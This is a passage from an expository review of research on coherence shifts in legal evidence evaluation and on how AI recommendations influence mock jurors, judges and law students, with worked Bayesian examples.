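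The linear form also assumes that a push has the same effect whether or not the juror already agrees with it. This isn't true in ECHO when the assistant's recommendation is added to Parry's case as a fourth item of evidence, with the same weights as the others. Without a recommendation, the identification is rated 0.55 and the alibi 0.37. A recommendation to convict changes these ratings only to 0.57 and 0.35, while a recommendation to acquit brings both to 0.51. Disagreement therefore changes the alibi rating about seven times as much as agreement does. This result comes from one tiny network and doesn't predict how real jurors would respond.

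Timing is missing too. Simon and Read expect people to take information more or less at face value early on and to be harder to sway once their beliefs have begun to settle. On this view, a recommendation to acquit might reverse a juror's leaning in the first hour of a trial but have almost no effect on the last day.

The linear example also treats the assistant's influence as fixed. In a network, the belief that the assistant is right would be a node like any other, so the juror's leaning would change how far she trusted the advice. She might judge the assistant more reliable because it agreed with her about Parry, and then lean further toward guilt because she now trusted its recommendation more.

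### The case that shifting is a mistake

Simon and Read don't regard coherence as a fault in itself. They think it usually serves people well, though the same process can produce both good and bad reasoning. They discuss an old study in which participants read about Bob, who considers Jim stupid and boring. Bob then reads some poems he loves and learns that Jim wrote them. Asked how Bob would react, 46% said he would think better of Jim, and 29% said he would think worse of the poems. Either change restores coherence, but only the first is reasonable. Good poems are evidence about the person who wrote them, but Bob has already read and enjoyed these poems, so his opinion of Jim gives him no reason to think less of them.

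Simon and Read judge reasoning by three norms. First, conclusions should rest only on what is relevant to the task, with each relevant matter given its due weight. Second, an item should keep its value unless something logically related to it changes. Third, reasoning should run from the evidence to the conclusion, never backwards. Coherence shifts can break all three norms, and Simon and Read see signs of this in harms such as the conviction of innocent people.

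After deciding the libel suit against Jack Smith, participants judged a dispute over staff bonuses at another company, Infoscience, which ran an internet bulletin board. As in Smith's case, one side compared the internet to a telephone system and the other to a newspaper. Smith had nothing to do with Infoscience, so his character should not have mattered. But whether participants had read that he was an honest investor or a malicious one affected their verdicts on the bonuses. Simon and Read trace the influence from Smith's record to his motive, then to the libel verdict and the newspaper comparison, and finally to the second case. The experiment measured verdicts as well as ratings of the arguments, and both changed.

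Within the libel suit, too, the correlation between blaming the message for the harm and comparing the internet to a newspaper rose from −0.30 before the case to 0.53 after the verdict, although the two questions are logically unrelated.

Dan Kahan, a legal scholar writing for the Cultural Cognition Project, argues that this kind of reasoning also makes verdicts less accurate. His argument uses the likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, which is how many times more probable it is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. A fact-finder who starts at even odds and hears evidence with a ratio of 4 should move to 4 to 1 odds of guilt. In Kahan's model, people inflate the ratio of new evidence for the side they already favour, and the more confident they are, the more they inflate it.

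Kahan simulated cases with four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence, drawing their strengths at random. Far fewer cases ended up close than with unbiased reasoning, and there were many more false convictions than false acquittals. The imbalance arises because he set the standard of proof at a probability of 95%, so the right verdict in a close case is not guilty. A fact-finder who becomes overconfident of innocence still reaches that verdict, but one who becomes overconfident of guilt convicts wrongly.

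Kahan says that he made up the numbers for illustration and that nobody knows the true values. The simulation shows what kind of errors to expect if people inflate likelihood ratios, but it doesn't measure how often courts make them. It also assumes that a coherence shift is a change in likelihood ratios, which is debatable.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians hold that people should revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability, and some re-rating of evidence follows from those rules. Dahlman and Mackor (2019), in *Coherence and probability in legal evidence*, give the example of a witness who identifies the defendant as the gunman and a forensic report of gunshot residue on his hand. The residue makes it more probable that he fired the gun, which makes it more probable that a witness would identify him. The two items therefore support each other, even though the witness knew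 nothing about the residue.

The same holds in Parry's case. Assume for simplicity that the man at the gate was the thief, and that before hearing any evidence the juror thinks there is a 50% chance that he was Parry. Suppose the customer would pick out Parry's photograph 80% of the time if the man was Parry and 20% of the time if he was someone else. The identification then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so the juror's odds that the man was Parry become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the gate log has a likelihood ratio of 3, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%.

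The probability that the customer picked the right man has risen from 80% to 92%, and the juror should now be more confident that the customer was right, although she has learned nothing new about the light or the distance. But the likelihood ratio of the identification is still 4, because it depends on how well the customer could see and remember a face. If she raises the ratio to 12 because the identification now seems more trustworthy, she arrives at odds of 36 to 1, or about 97%. She has then counted the log twice, once as evidence in its own right and once by treating the identification as stronger evidence.

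An evidence rating might measure two different things, and experiments on coherence shifts haven't always separated them. In the O'Reilly murder case, Read and colleagues asked participants whether the technician's identification "makes it likely" that the man leaving the office was the defendant. Some may have judged the strength of the identification as evidence, while others may have reported how likely they now thought it was that the man was O'Reilly. A higher rating would be a mistake for the first group but could be sensible for the second.

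Researchers can't fully avoid this problem by writing nearly independent items of evidence. Dahlman and Mackor's witness and forensic report have no direct connection, but they support each other because both bear on whether the defendant fired the gun. Simon and Read report that adding DNA evidence to an employee theft case led participants to convict more often, trust the eyewitness more and give less credit to the alibi. Bayesian updating would produce some of these changes.

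The DNA evidence even changed what participants thought about the flower trade. The defendant had paid off a debt soon after the theft, and said his sister had given him the money to repay a loan he had made her for her flower shop. He said he couldn't prove it because florists usually deal in cash. Participants were less willing to believe this about florists when there was DNA evidence against him. That can be reasonable, because the claim came from the defendant, and there is less reason to believe a man who is probably lying about the theft.

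The Bayesian reply does not explain all of the shift, however. It gives no reason why Smith's character should affect the bonuses at Infoscience, or why the death of a student's brother should change the evidence that she cheated. It also does not explain why interns assigned to the prosecution saw a weaker defence case than interns assigned to the defence, since an assigned role is not evidence about guilt. Probability theory implies that people should stay uncertain when the evidence is evenly balanced, and most people in these experiments did not. Some of the measured shift is probably legitimate, but these results are hard to explain unless a good part of it is error.

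### Amaya's defence of coherence

In *Coherence, Evidence, and Legal Proof*, Amaya (2013) goes further than the Bayesians by making coherence the standard for a justified finding of fact. In her theory, a belief about what happened is justified if an epistemically responsible fact-finder (one who investigates and reasons with proper care) might hold it in similar circumstances because of its coherence.

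In the procedure she proposes, as Dahlman and Mackor summarise it, the fact-finder collects the evidence and the possible hypotheses, and constructs several rival accounts of what happened. The fact-finder then tries to improve each account by adding, dropping or reinterpreting elements, and finally accepts the most coherent one, provided that it meets the legal standard of proof.

Amaya thus allows fact-finders to reinterpret evidence, but they have to do so for every account. The juror may ask how the neighbour could be mistaken if Parry is guilty, as long as she also asks how the customer could be mistaken if he is innocent. In a coherence shift, people typically reinterpret the evidence for one side only. To guard against this danger, which Dahlman and Mackor call coherence bias, Amaya gives hypotheses compatible with innocence some acceptability from the start. She also requires guilt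 to satisfy the reasonable doubt standard and fact-finders to look for alternative explanations.

Amaya and Simon therefore disagree less than they might seem to, because she defends a way of justifying verdicts while he describes how people tend to reason without intervention. It is harder to say whether real fact-finders can follow her procedure. Simon and Read argue that people are mostly unaware of their own shifts and that warnings rarely help, so a juror could sincerely believe she had given both accounts a fair hearing even if she had not. In Carbone's experiment, making mock jurors write down the flaws in each item of evidence had no detectable effect on their ratings.

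A trial can also produce a very coherent story of an innocent man's guilt. Amaya notes that critics, including the philosophers Elijah Millgram and Erik Olsson, deny that the most coherent hypotheses are likely to be true. Thagard and Verbeurgt answer that observations have priority, which ties the accepted story to the world. This answer is reasonable for a scientist with stable measurements but weaker for a juror, because a coherence shift changes how she rates the observations themselves. If she comes to think that the car park was quite well lit, the identification no longer constrains her story.

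The best argument for coherence may be that nobody can carry out the Bayesian alternative in full. Thagard considered converting one of his larger ECHO networks, about the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy, into the kind of probabilistic network that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. The ECHO network had 143 propositions, and the conversion would have needed 45,348 conditional probabilities, only 469 of which could be taken directly from the original. A juror could not do this for a two-week trial. Thagard suggests that ECHO can efficiently approximate reasoning with probabilities.

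But the approximation is poor in one relevant respect, because ECHO's links are symmetric. The identification strengthens the belief in guilt, which strengthens the identification, which then strengthens the belief in guilt again. Pearl's method keeps the support a belief gets from its causes separate from the support it gets from its effects, so an item doesn't receive its own contribution back as if it were new.

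### Counting advice twice

An AI assistant's recommendation is especially easy to count more than once, because it is usually based on the same file the fact-finder is reading. Suppose the juror assigns likelihood ratios of 4 to the identification, 3 to the log and 1/3 to the alibi. Starting from even odds, she reaches odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability of guilt. The assistant has read the same three items and recommends conviction. If she has already weighed them correctly, the recommendation adds no information and she should stay at 80%.

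Suppose she instead treats the assistant as a further witness, with a ratio of 3. The odds of Parry's guilt rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. Because she is now surer that he is guilty, she re-rates the identification at 6 and the alibi at ½. The new odds are 6 × 3 × ½ × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%. She has counted the assistant's advice twice, once directly and again through the evidence she re-rated because of it, although the advice came entirely from three items she had already considered.

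The linear example contains the same double counting. A push of 0.1 raised the leaning by 0.2, from 0.1 to 0.3. Half of that increase came directly from the advice, and the other half came indirectly, through the four evidence ratings.

The juror still has reason to consider the assistant's advice. It may draw on a page she missed or on research into how often witnesses misidentify strangers at dusk. If she has good reason to doubt her own weighing of the evidence, a second opinion also deserves some weight, even if it adds no facts. But she should count each part of the advice only once. If the assistant explains that identifications at such a distance are usually reliable, and she raises her rating of the customer for that reason, she has already used that part of the advice and shouldn't then count the recommendation as separate support.

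This is difficult when the assistant gives only a recommendation, because she can't tell how much of it rests on things she has already considered. It would be harder still in a jury room where several jurors had consulted the same assistant. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation, although part of it would come from the advice they shared.

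## Does an early leaning make the shift larger?

An AI recommendation shown at the start of a case could give a juror a leaning before she has heard most of the evidence. An assistant could also create a leaning by asking a judge to enter a provisional view halfway through the file. In experiments without AI, people who lean one way tend to interpret the next piece of evidence to fit that leaning, which is some reason for concern. But asking people to state a leaning hasn't measurably enlarged the coherence shift, and in several recent legal experiments, the evidence people saw last affected their judgments of guilt more than the evidence they saw first.

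### The case for expecting a larger shift

Psychologists who study consumer and medical choices use the term "predecisional information distortion" for the effect of an early favourite. DeKay (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion*, describes it as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the juror in Parry's case hears about the gate log first and starts to suspect him. When the neighbour then gives Parry an alibi, the juror finds it weaker than she would have without the suspicion. The alibi therefore does little to change her mind, and she still suspects him when she hears the next witness.

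J. Edward Russo and his colleagues developed the usual way to measure this distortion. People rate each item as it arrives and say which option is leading, and the researchers test whether the current leader predicts the rating of the next item. Like the before-and-after method of Simon and his colleagues, this method measures evidence ratings, but it records them while the leaning is still forming.

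In *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013) showed how much an early favourite can matter. They had students choose between two risky options, such as gambles or medical treatments, and revealed one feature at a time. The first feature strongly favoured one option and the fourth strongly favoured the other. The researchers randomly swapped the order of these two features so they could steer students toward either option at the start, while everyone eventually saw the same information.

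Students chose an option 65% of the time when the first feature favoured it, and 38% of the time when the first feature favoured the other option. On a nine-point scale, they also rated the later features 0.41 points more favourable to their early favourite than a control group did who rated the features without choosing. This distortion statistically accounted for just over half of the first feature's effect on the choices.

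Kurt Carlson and Russo gave mock jurors a civil case (126 students) or a criminal case (122 students), then repeated the experiment with 148 people from the jury pool at a Wisconsin courthouse, according to the American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001). Participants first watched the court's video telling jurors not to form hasty opinions. As they read the witness statements, they marked which side each statement favoured, which verdict they were leaning toward and how confident they were that it would win.

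About 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors distorted the evidence toward the verdict they currently favoured. Random variation alone would make about half of an unbiased group appear to do so, so these percentages overstate how common the bias was. But the distortion grew with confidence in the leading verdict, and was about twice as large among the prospective jurors as among the students. Carlson and Russo suggest that the prospective jurors held stronger beliefs before the trial began. They advise that "any form of overall judgment should be delayed as long as possible".

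This advice would help if forming or stating an overall judgment early makes the distortion worse. To find out, researchers have to compare people who state an early leaning with people who don't.

### Asking for a leaning halfway through

Engel, Timme and Glöckner (2020), in *Coherence-based reasoning and order effects in legal judgments*, made this comparison in two experiments, with 221 and 332 participants. An earlier version of the article, *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (2017), describes the design and results in detail. The question matters in practice in Germany, where a criminal case goes to trial only if a judge first finds, on a provisional view of the evidence, that the defendant is sufficiently likely to be guilty.

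The researchers took the usual ratings before and after a version of the case against Hans, the employee accused of theft. Participants could see each item only once. Halfway through, the researchers asked roughly half of them to think about the case and say whether they leaned toward guilty or not guilty, adding that their answer would not bind them.

Both experiments also varied the order of the evidence. In the first, some participants read all the incriminating evidence before the exonerating evidence, while others read the two mixed together. The second added a group who read the exonerating evidence first. If an early leaning biases how people read all the later evidence, participants who started with the incriminating evidence should have convicted most often, especially if they had stated their leaning.

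The opposite happened. The table shows the researchers' statistical estimates for participants in the second experiment who stated a leaning.

| Order of the evidence | Leaned toward guilt halfway | Final estimate that Hans was guilty | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Exonerating first | 12% | 64% | 58% |

The group most inclined to convict halfway through was the least likely to convict at the end. This recency effect was about as strong among participants who had not stated a leaning. Participants in the first experiment who read the incriminating evidence first also gave lower estimates of guilt than those who read mixed evidence, although the difference in verdicts was not statistically significant.

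The coherence shift appeared in every group. On a scale from −5 to 5, ratings moved toward the participant's own verdict by an average of 0.42 points in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second, roughly half the movement in the libel suit experiments. Neither the order of the evidence nor the request for a leaning significantly changed the size of the shift.

That result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Judging by the standard errors Engel and colleagues report, each experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.3 points between participants who stated a leaning and those who didn't. They would very probably have detected a doubling of the shift, but could easily have missed an increase of a quarter.

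Participants who weren't asked which way they leaned probably formed a leaning anyway, as students memorising the libel suit apparently did. The experiments with Hans therefore compare a stated leaning with a private one and can't show what would happen to a juror with no leaning.

Engel and colleagues conclude that people correct for the bias in their provisional verdicts, and that courts need not worry about judges forming them. The first conclusion is generous. Someone who has read only incriminating evidence should lean toward guilt, and less so after reading the other side. But all three groups ended up with the same evidence, so an accurate correction would have made their conviction rates about equal. Instead, the rates ended up 25 points apart, in the opposite direction from the provisional verdicts.

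Early leanings also partly persisted. Among people who read the evidence in the same order, those who had leaned toward guilt put the final probability of guilt about 24 percentage points higher than those who had leaned toward innocence. But the researchers did not assign these leanings, so some of the gap may exist because some people found the whole case against Hans more convincing than others did.

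### Looking for contrary evidence, then discounting it

A leaning could also affect which evidence people choose to look at. Mischkowski, Glöckner and Lewisch (2021), in *Information search, coherence effects, and their interplay in legal decision making*, had 315 people across four studies investigate three invented cases, each with 12 items of evidence. Participants clicked on items to read them. After each item, they rated how strongly it supported guilt or innocence, then estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the crime. They could stop whenever they felt ready to give a verdict. Some participants saw labels showing what each item was about or which side it favoured. Others saw only random letter codes, so they could not choose items to suit their view.

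People who saw informative labels tended to pick evidence against their current view, mainly in the middle of the search, although the researchers had expected people to seek out evidence that agreed with them. People who saw only letter codes showed no such pattern. Most participants still read all the evidence, and only 19% skipped any of it in at least one of their three cases.

But they interpreted the evidence they found to fit their leaning. Moving from certainty of innocence to certainty of guilt was associated with a rise of about 40% of the scale in the rating of the next item. This figure of 0.40 is one of the closest things in the legal research to a direct estimate of feedback strength, and it was similar from the first items to the last. It is probably too high, because the researchers, unlike Engel and colleagues, had no ratings of the same evidence from before the case. A participant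 who found everything suspicious would therefore give high ratings to both the defendant's guilt and the next item, even if neither judgment influenced the other.

Letting people choose which evidence to read did not significantly change the size of the effect. If anything, people who could choose distorted their evaluations of the incriminating and neutral items slightly more. A juror who conscientiously asks to see the neighbour's phone records because she suspects Parry may therefore still find them unconvincing.

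### Judges asked for an intermediate judgment

The studies described so far used students and other members of the public. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 defence attorneys and 40 people without legal training, all in Poland. Participants read summaries of six real criminal cases and rated each defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. In each summary, one half was incriminating and the other exonerating, and the researchers varied which came first. For three of the six cases, participants also gave an intermediate judgment after the first half.

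Again, the later half had more influence. Changing the order moved the final rating by 14% of the scale for judges, 12% for prosecutors, 8% for attorneys and 21% for lay people. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so the study gives no good evidence that legal training protects against the order effect.

The intermediate judgment made the final rating more extreme in the direction of the second half of the evidence, away from the first impression. After reading incriminating and then exonerating evidence, participants who had rated guilt partway through were surer of innocence than those who had only read the evidence. When the order was reversed, they were surer of guilt.

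Wojciechowski and colleagues predicted this from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. In the model, answering a question changes a person's state of mind, which changes how the next piece of evidence affects them. Contrast might be a simpler explanation. A judge who has just written down an 8 for guilt may be struck by how badly the second half of the file fits that number.

The study measured ratings of guilt but not of the evidence, so it can't show whether the coherence shift grew. Participants also filled in the booklets at home, where nobody could check that they read the two halves in order. The researchers repeated the test with psychology students under supervision and found both effects again, although only the order effect reappeared when the students came back three weeks later. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) used a variation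 on the design to test language models on the same cases, and found that they were also sensitive to the order of the evidence.

### How the results fit together

Carlson and Russo found that distortion rises with confidence, and Mischkowski and colleagues found that ratings follow the current estimate of guilt. Neither result implies that stating a leaning makes a person more confident in it. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of stating a leaning with 223 students choosing between gambles. The early steer affected the students' choices whether or not the researchers asked them along the way which gamble was leading. Stating a leaning first made no difference to the ratings in the libel suit either.

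Distortion can increase when something does strengthen an early leaning. In another experiment by Miller and colleagues, some students could still see the earlier features of the gambles each time a new one appeared. This reinforced their early preference, and their ratings of later features shifted toward it by 1.08 points, compared with 0.30 for the other students. Yet the early steer affected both groups' final choices about equally. The researchers suspect that students reconsidered the gambles once they could see all the features together. Measuring only choices would not have revealed the increase in distortion.

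It is harder to explain why early information had more influence in the gambles while late evidence had more influence in the legal cases. The difference may be partly due to the amount of contrary evidence. Miller's students saw one strong feature that counted against their favourite, whereas the jurors in Hans's case and the Polish judges read a block of evidence for the other side just before deciding. DeKay offers a similar explanation for studies in which doctors showed no primacy effect. Those studies asked more questions about the later information, which may have drawn more attention to it.

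Verdicts and evidence ratings may also respond differently to order. In an experiment that Carbone describes running with Steve Charman and others, the first item of evidence influenced how people rated the next one, but the last item influenced the verdict most. Even two measures of the outcome differed in *Law and order effects*, where Maegherman and colleagues (2021) gave 407 law students a murder case and found a recency effect on ratings of guilt but none on conviction rates.

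The studies also differ in timing, since Carlson and Russo's participants rated each statement as they read it, while Engel and colleagues collected ratings only before the case and after the verdict. A juror in the second study who leaned toward guilt might have discounted Hans's alibi when she first read it, then given it more weight after changing her mind. Her final ratings would show only a shift toward acquittal. An early leaning can therefore distort how a juror reads the evidence for a while without making the final shift larger.

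Engel and colleagues found that coherence shifts did not account for the effect of order on judgments, although they did in the studies of gambles. So late evidence did not seem to change the verdict by changing which way the ratings shifted. Perhaps people remembered the last items better, or gave them more weight without rating them as stronger.

The shift might also depend on how long people have to settle into a first impression, but the evidence is weak. In another of Carbone's experiments, mock jurors read the defence case either immediately after the prosecution's or after a delay. Among those who acquitted, the coherence shift was slightly smaller without the delay, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

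### What this implies for early AI advice

These experiments give little reason to fear that an assistant will enlarge the coherence shift just by asking a judge for a provisional view. Advice that makes her more confident is a greater concern. Suppose a recommendation raises a juror's estimate of Parry's guilt from 50% to 70%. If the figure of 0.40 from Mischkowski and colleagues applied to her, she would rate the next piece of evidence 8 points higher on a 100-point scale of guilt. The true effect is probably smaller, but it could recur with every piece of evidence she read while she still trusted the recommendation. Keeping the recommendation on the screen might also reinforce her leaning, much as the repeated information did in the gambles.

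In Hans's case, strong evidence for the other side overturned many early leanings, but it might not overturn an early AI recommendation so easily. Participants knew that their leaning rested on half of the evidence, so they had an obvious reason to revise it. An assistant, by contrast, has usually processed the whole file before it recommends anything. When the juror reaches the neighbour's alibi, she may assume that the assistant has already considered it and found it unconvincing. The alibi would then do less to change her mind than if she had formed the suspicion herself.

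An AI recommendation can also push many people the same way. Without one, jurors with different attitudes may lean in different directions and argue about it. Carbone found that mock jurors with more favourable attitudes to the prosecution were somewhat more likely to shift toward guilt, though the correlation was only 0.18 and he measured the attitudes after the trial, when the case might have changed them. If all twelve jurors start with the same recommendation, they are more likely to make errors in the same direction.

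On the other hand, people may find it easier to dismiss a machine's view than their own. A juror who has worked out for herself that Parry did it has reasons she finds convincing, while a bare recommendation gives her none. She may distrust the assistant, or expect mistakes and look harder for them. Engel and Glöckner's interns did re-rate the evidence to suit a side they hadn't chosen, so a leaning can have an effect even when it comes from outside. But they had first built an argument for that side, which a juror who glances at a recommendation hasn't done. Experiments can test how much of a leaning AI advice creates by showing it to people either before or after they judge for themselves.

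## Do AI recommendations change mock verdicts and the reading of evidence?

People who see an AI's recommendation before they judge a case tend to move their judgment of guilt part of the way toward it, even when all the evidence points the other way. Researchers know much less about whether these people also change how they rate the evidence. A literature search found no study, legal or otherwise, that had people rate the same evidence before and after AI advice.

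### Advice before or after the juror's own judgment

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants in a homicide case, a threats case and a trespass case. Each case came with seven witness testimonies that all supported the same verdict, although two were somewhat ambiguous. Participants also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, that rated the probability of guilt as either "high" or "low". The researchers made this assessment match the testimonies in the first two cases and contradict them in the third, and they didn't tell participants how accurate the system was.

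One group saw the AI's assessment first and either confirmed or changed it. They then gave their own judgment, with the assessment no longer on the screen. The other group gave their own judgment first and saw the assessment afterwards. Everyone answered "high", "medium" or "low", and an answer counted as accurate only if it matched the testimonies, so "medium" was always an error.

When the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who judged before seeing its assessment were accurate, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. When the AI was right, 63% of the people who saw its assessments first judged both cases accurately, compared with 35% of those who judged before seeing them.

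After seeing the AI's wrong assessment, 58 of the 150 participants gave the accurate answer, 67 chose "medium", and only 25 accepted the assessment outright. The wrong advice mostly left people unsure and seldom reversed their verdict. Judging the case beforehand offered little protection, since accuracy in that group fell from 66% to 43% once they saw the AI's assessment.

A second experiment tested 260 Spanish speakers from several countries on nine cases. The researchers removed the ambiguous testimonies, leaving five clear ones per case, and made the AI wrong in three cases. Participants now gave their own judgment of guilt on a finer scale, from 0 to 100.

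| Testimonies point to | AI's assessment of guilt | Average rating before seeing the AI | Average rating after seeing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocence | High (wrong) | 18.1 | 28.2 |
| Guilt | Low (wrong) | 79.8 | 70.8 |
| Innocence | Low (right) | 18.9 | 16.9 |
| Guilt | High (right) | 77.8 | 81.3 |

The researchers randomly assigned people to judge either before or after seeing the AI's advice, so the two columns come from different people. Wrong advice moved the average rating by 9 or 10 points, compared with 2 to 4 points for right advice. Neither difference with right advice was statistically significant by itself.

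Agudo and colleagues conclude that wrong advice harms judgments more than right advice improves them. Wrong advice did move the ratings more, but participants were already near the correct end of the scale, so right advice had little room to move them. If "high" advice is treated as 100 and "low" advice as 0, the average rating moved 11% to 16% of the way toward the advice in all four rows. People seem to have given the AI a modest and fairly constant weight whether or not it was right.

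Both experiments measured judgments of guilt but did not ask participants to rate the evidence. A participant whose judgment went from 18 to 28 may have decided that the witnesses were less reliable than they had seemed, which would be a coherence shift. She may equally have trusted them as much as before and allowed for the AI's disagreement, which would not be one. The cases were also an unusual place to look for coherence shifts, because the testimonies did not conflict. In the trial of Parry, the garden centre employee, a juror who moves toward acquittal can start to trust the neighbour more. In these experiments, there was no witness who supported the AI's judgment for participants to believe.

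### When a judge and an AI disagree

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, tested whether mock jurors treat a machine's recommendation differently from a person's. They ran two experiments, with 1,735 and 1,731 participants, in Japan, where lay judges sit with professional judges and help decide both guilt and the sentence. In each experiment, participants read about a defendant who had killed a relative and marked their choice of sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

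A judge and an AI always recommended different sentences. For half of the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence, and for the other half the recommendations were swapped. The researchers also varied the circumstances of the crime. In the first experiment, the defendant had strangled either a husband who regularly abused her or a husband whose chronic illness she was tired of. In the second, a man had killed either his terminally ill mother, who wanted to die, or a mother he resented because he was under pressure to leave the house.

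In each experiment, more than half of the participants failed at least one of three questions about what they had read, which left 787 people in the first and 860 in the second for the main analyses. Mitigating circumstances lowered the average from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second. It made no significant difference which sentence came from the judge and which from the AI.

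This is reasonable evidence that participants had no strong preference between the two sources, but it doesn't show how much the AI influenced them. Suppose the average sentence without advice would be 4.5. If the judge's and the AI's recommendations each moved it two points in opposite directions, the average would still be 4.5, the same as if participants had ignored both.

More generally, let J be the judge's pull and A the AI's. When the judge favours prison, the average is 4.5 + J − A, and when the AI favours prison, it is 4.5 − J + A. The difference between the groups is 2(J − A), which is zero whenever the pulls are equal, whatever their size. The samples were big enough to detect a difference of about 0.4 points between the groups fairly reliably, so the two pulls probably differed by no more than about 0.2 points. To measure A itself, the researchers would have needed a group with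 no recommendation and a group with only the AI's recommendation.

Watamura and colleagues measured sentences, not verdicts, and guilt was not in dispute. Participants did rate statements about the defendant's responsibility, such as whether she was "not completely at fault", but only once, after sentencing, as a check that they had noticed the mitigating circumstances.

*Decision-makers' Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) also found no special deference to machines, in a task outside the courts. Across two experiments, 1,509 participants made employment decisions about Dutch schoolteachers. They received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

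However, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, again whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. A juror's existing attitudes could similarly affect how much she trusts an assistant. If she already thinks that staff commit most shop thefts, a recommendation to convict Parry may influence her more than one to acquit him. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured whether people followed the prediction, not how they rated the other evidence about the teacher.

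### A working assistant and real court files

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on files from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond to the claim. In the debt cases they studied, the plaintiff is usually a company that has bought the debt, and court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements. They audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether.

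The assistant checks seven broad requirements, such as whether the plaintiff sued within four years of the last payment and whether sworn evidence supports the amount of the debt. For each one, it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and quotes the passages it relied on. The study recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training and assigned them at random to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases for up to 10 minutes each. The analysis compares 204 case evaluations from each group. The total of 408 is about half the 792 that 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would produce.

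On average across the seven requirements, the students were right about 88% of the time without the assistant and 94% with it. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Students with the assistant also spent about a quarter less time on each requirement. Their confidence was 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Aided students usually agreed with the assistant when it was right, including on requirements that unaided students got wrong. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided. Overall, aided students made fewer mistakes. The accuracy figures for each requirement work out to roughly 165 mistakes in about 1,430 decisions for unaided students, roughly 90 for aided students, and a little over 100 for the assistant. Since aided students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, they accepted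 about 50 at most, so some 40 or more of their own mistakes must have come from rejecting correct advice.

The assistant helped students most when they had to search many pages for one fact. With it, they also found 17 of the 18 cases in which the plaintiff had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, compared with 11 without it. But they did slightly worse at spotting problems with the debtor's address, finding 12 of 19 with the assistant and 13 without it.

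Each of these decisions concerns whether particular documents prove a particular point, so they are closer to the reading of evidence than a verdict is. But they don't show a coherence shift, because the assistant gave separate advice on every requirement. A student who changed her answer about the last payment date may simply have followed the advice about that date. The researchers could have tested for a shift by withholding the advice on that requirement and checking whether favourable advice on the other six made students more willing to accept the date. Most of the requirements also have a definite answer in the file, which leaves less to interpret than a customer's view across a dark car park.

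### When is it reasonable to follow the advice?

In both the experiments by Agudo and colleagues and the default judgment study, bad AI advice caused some people to make mistakes. These mistakes don't necessarily show bias, because sensible people also go wrong when a usually reliable adviser does.

In 2022, Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict, with an AI's help, which students would pass a class. They told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate and gave them 15 practice examples that supported this figure. In the main task of the first experiment, the researchers reversed some of the AI's predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58%. In a second experiment, with a similarly weakened AI, workers who had its help did worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring. Collins (2025) objects in *Is following AI advice "anchoring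 bias"?* that the workers had good reason to believe the AI and could have avoided the errors only by ignoring information they had no reason to doubt.

He also points out that when the AI was right, workers who used it did better than unaided workers. The measures that made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones. He thinks the more common problem is that people rely too little on good advice. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The law students in Los Angeles who worked with an assistant did slightly better than either unaided students or the assistant alone, although the gain over the assistant was not statistically significant.

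The objection has some force against the guilt ratings in the second experiment by Agudo and colleagues. The AI was right in two thirds of cases. If its assessment were independent of the testimonies, a "high" assessment should double the odds of guilt and a "low" one should halve them. Someone who starts at 18% and hears "high" should move to about 31%, and someone who starts at 80% and hears "low" should move to about 66%. After such wrong advice, participants averaged 28% and 71%. After right advice, the same calculation gives 10% and 88%, but participants averaged 17% and 81%. On these assumptions, people relied on the AI slightly too little, if anything.

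If the AI had read only the same five testimonies, however, a participant who had already weighed them properly shouldn't have moved at all. The researchers told participants that an AI would support them, but they had little way of knowing what else it might have considered. So the same ten-point movement could be too small, about right or entirely unjustified, depending on what participants reasonably believed about the AI.

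Agreement raises a similar difficulty. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that pathologists, who examine tissue samples, gave wrong AI estimates more weight when those estimates matched their own earlier errors. The paper attributes this to confirmation bias. But a pathologist who trusts her own judgment has some reason to think better of a system that agrees with her, and she can't tell whether they are both right or both wrong. The study measured the pathologists' estimates but not how they rated the tissue features that led to them.

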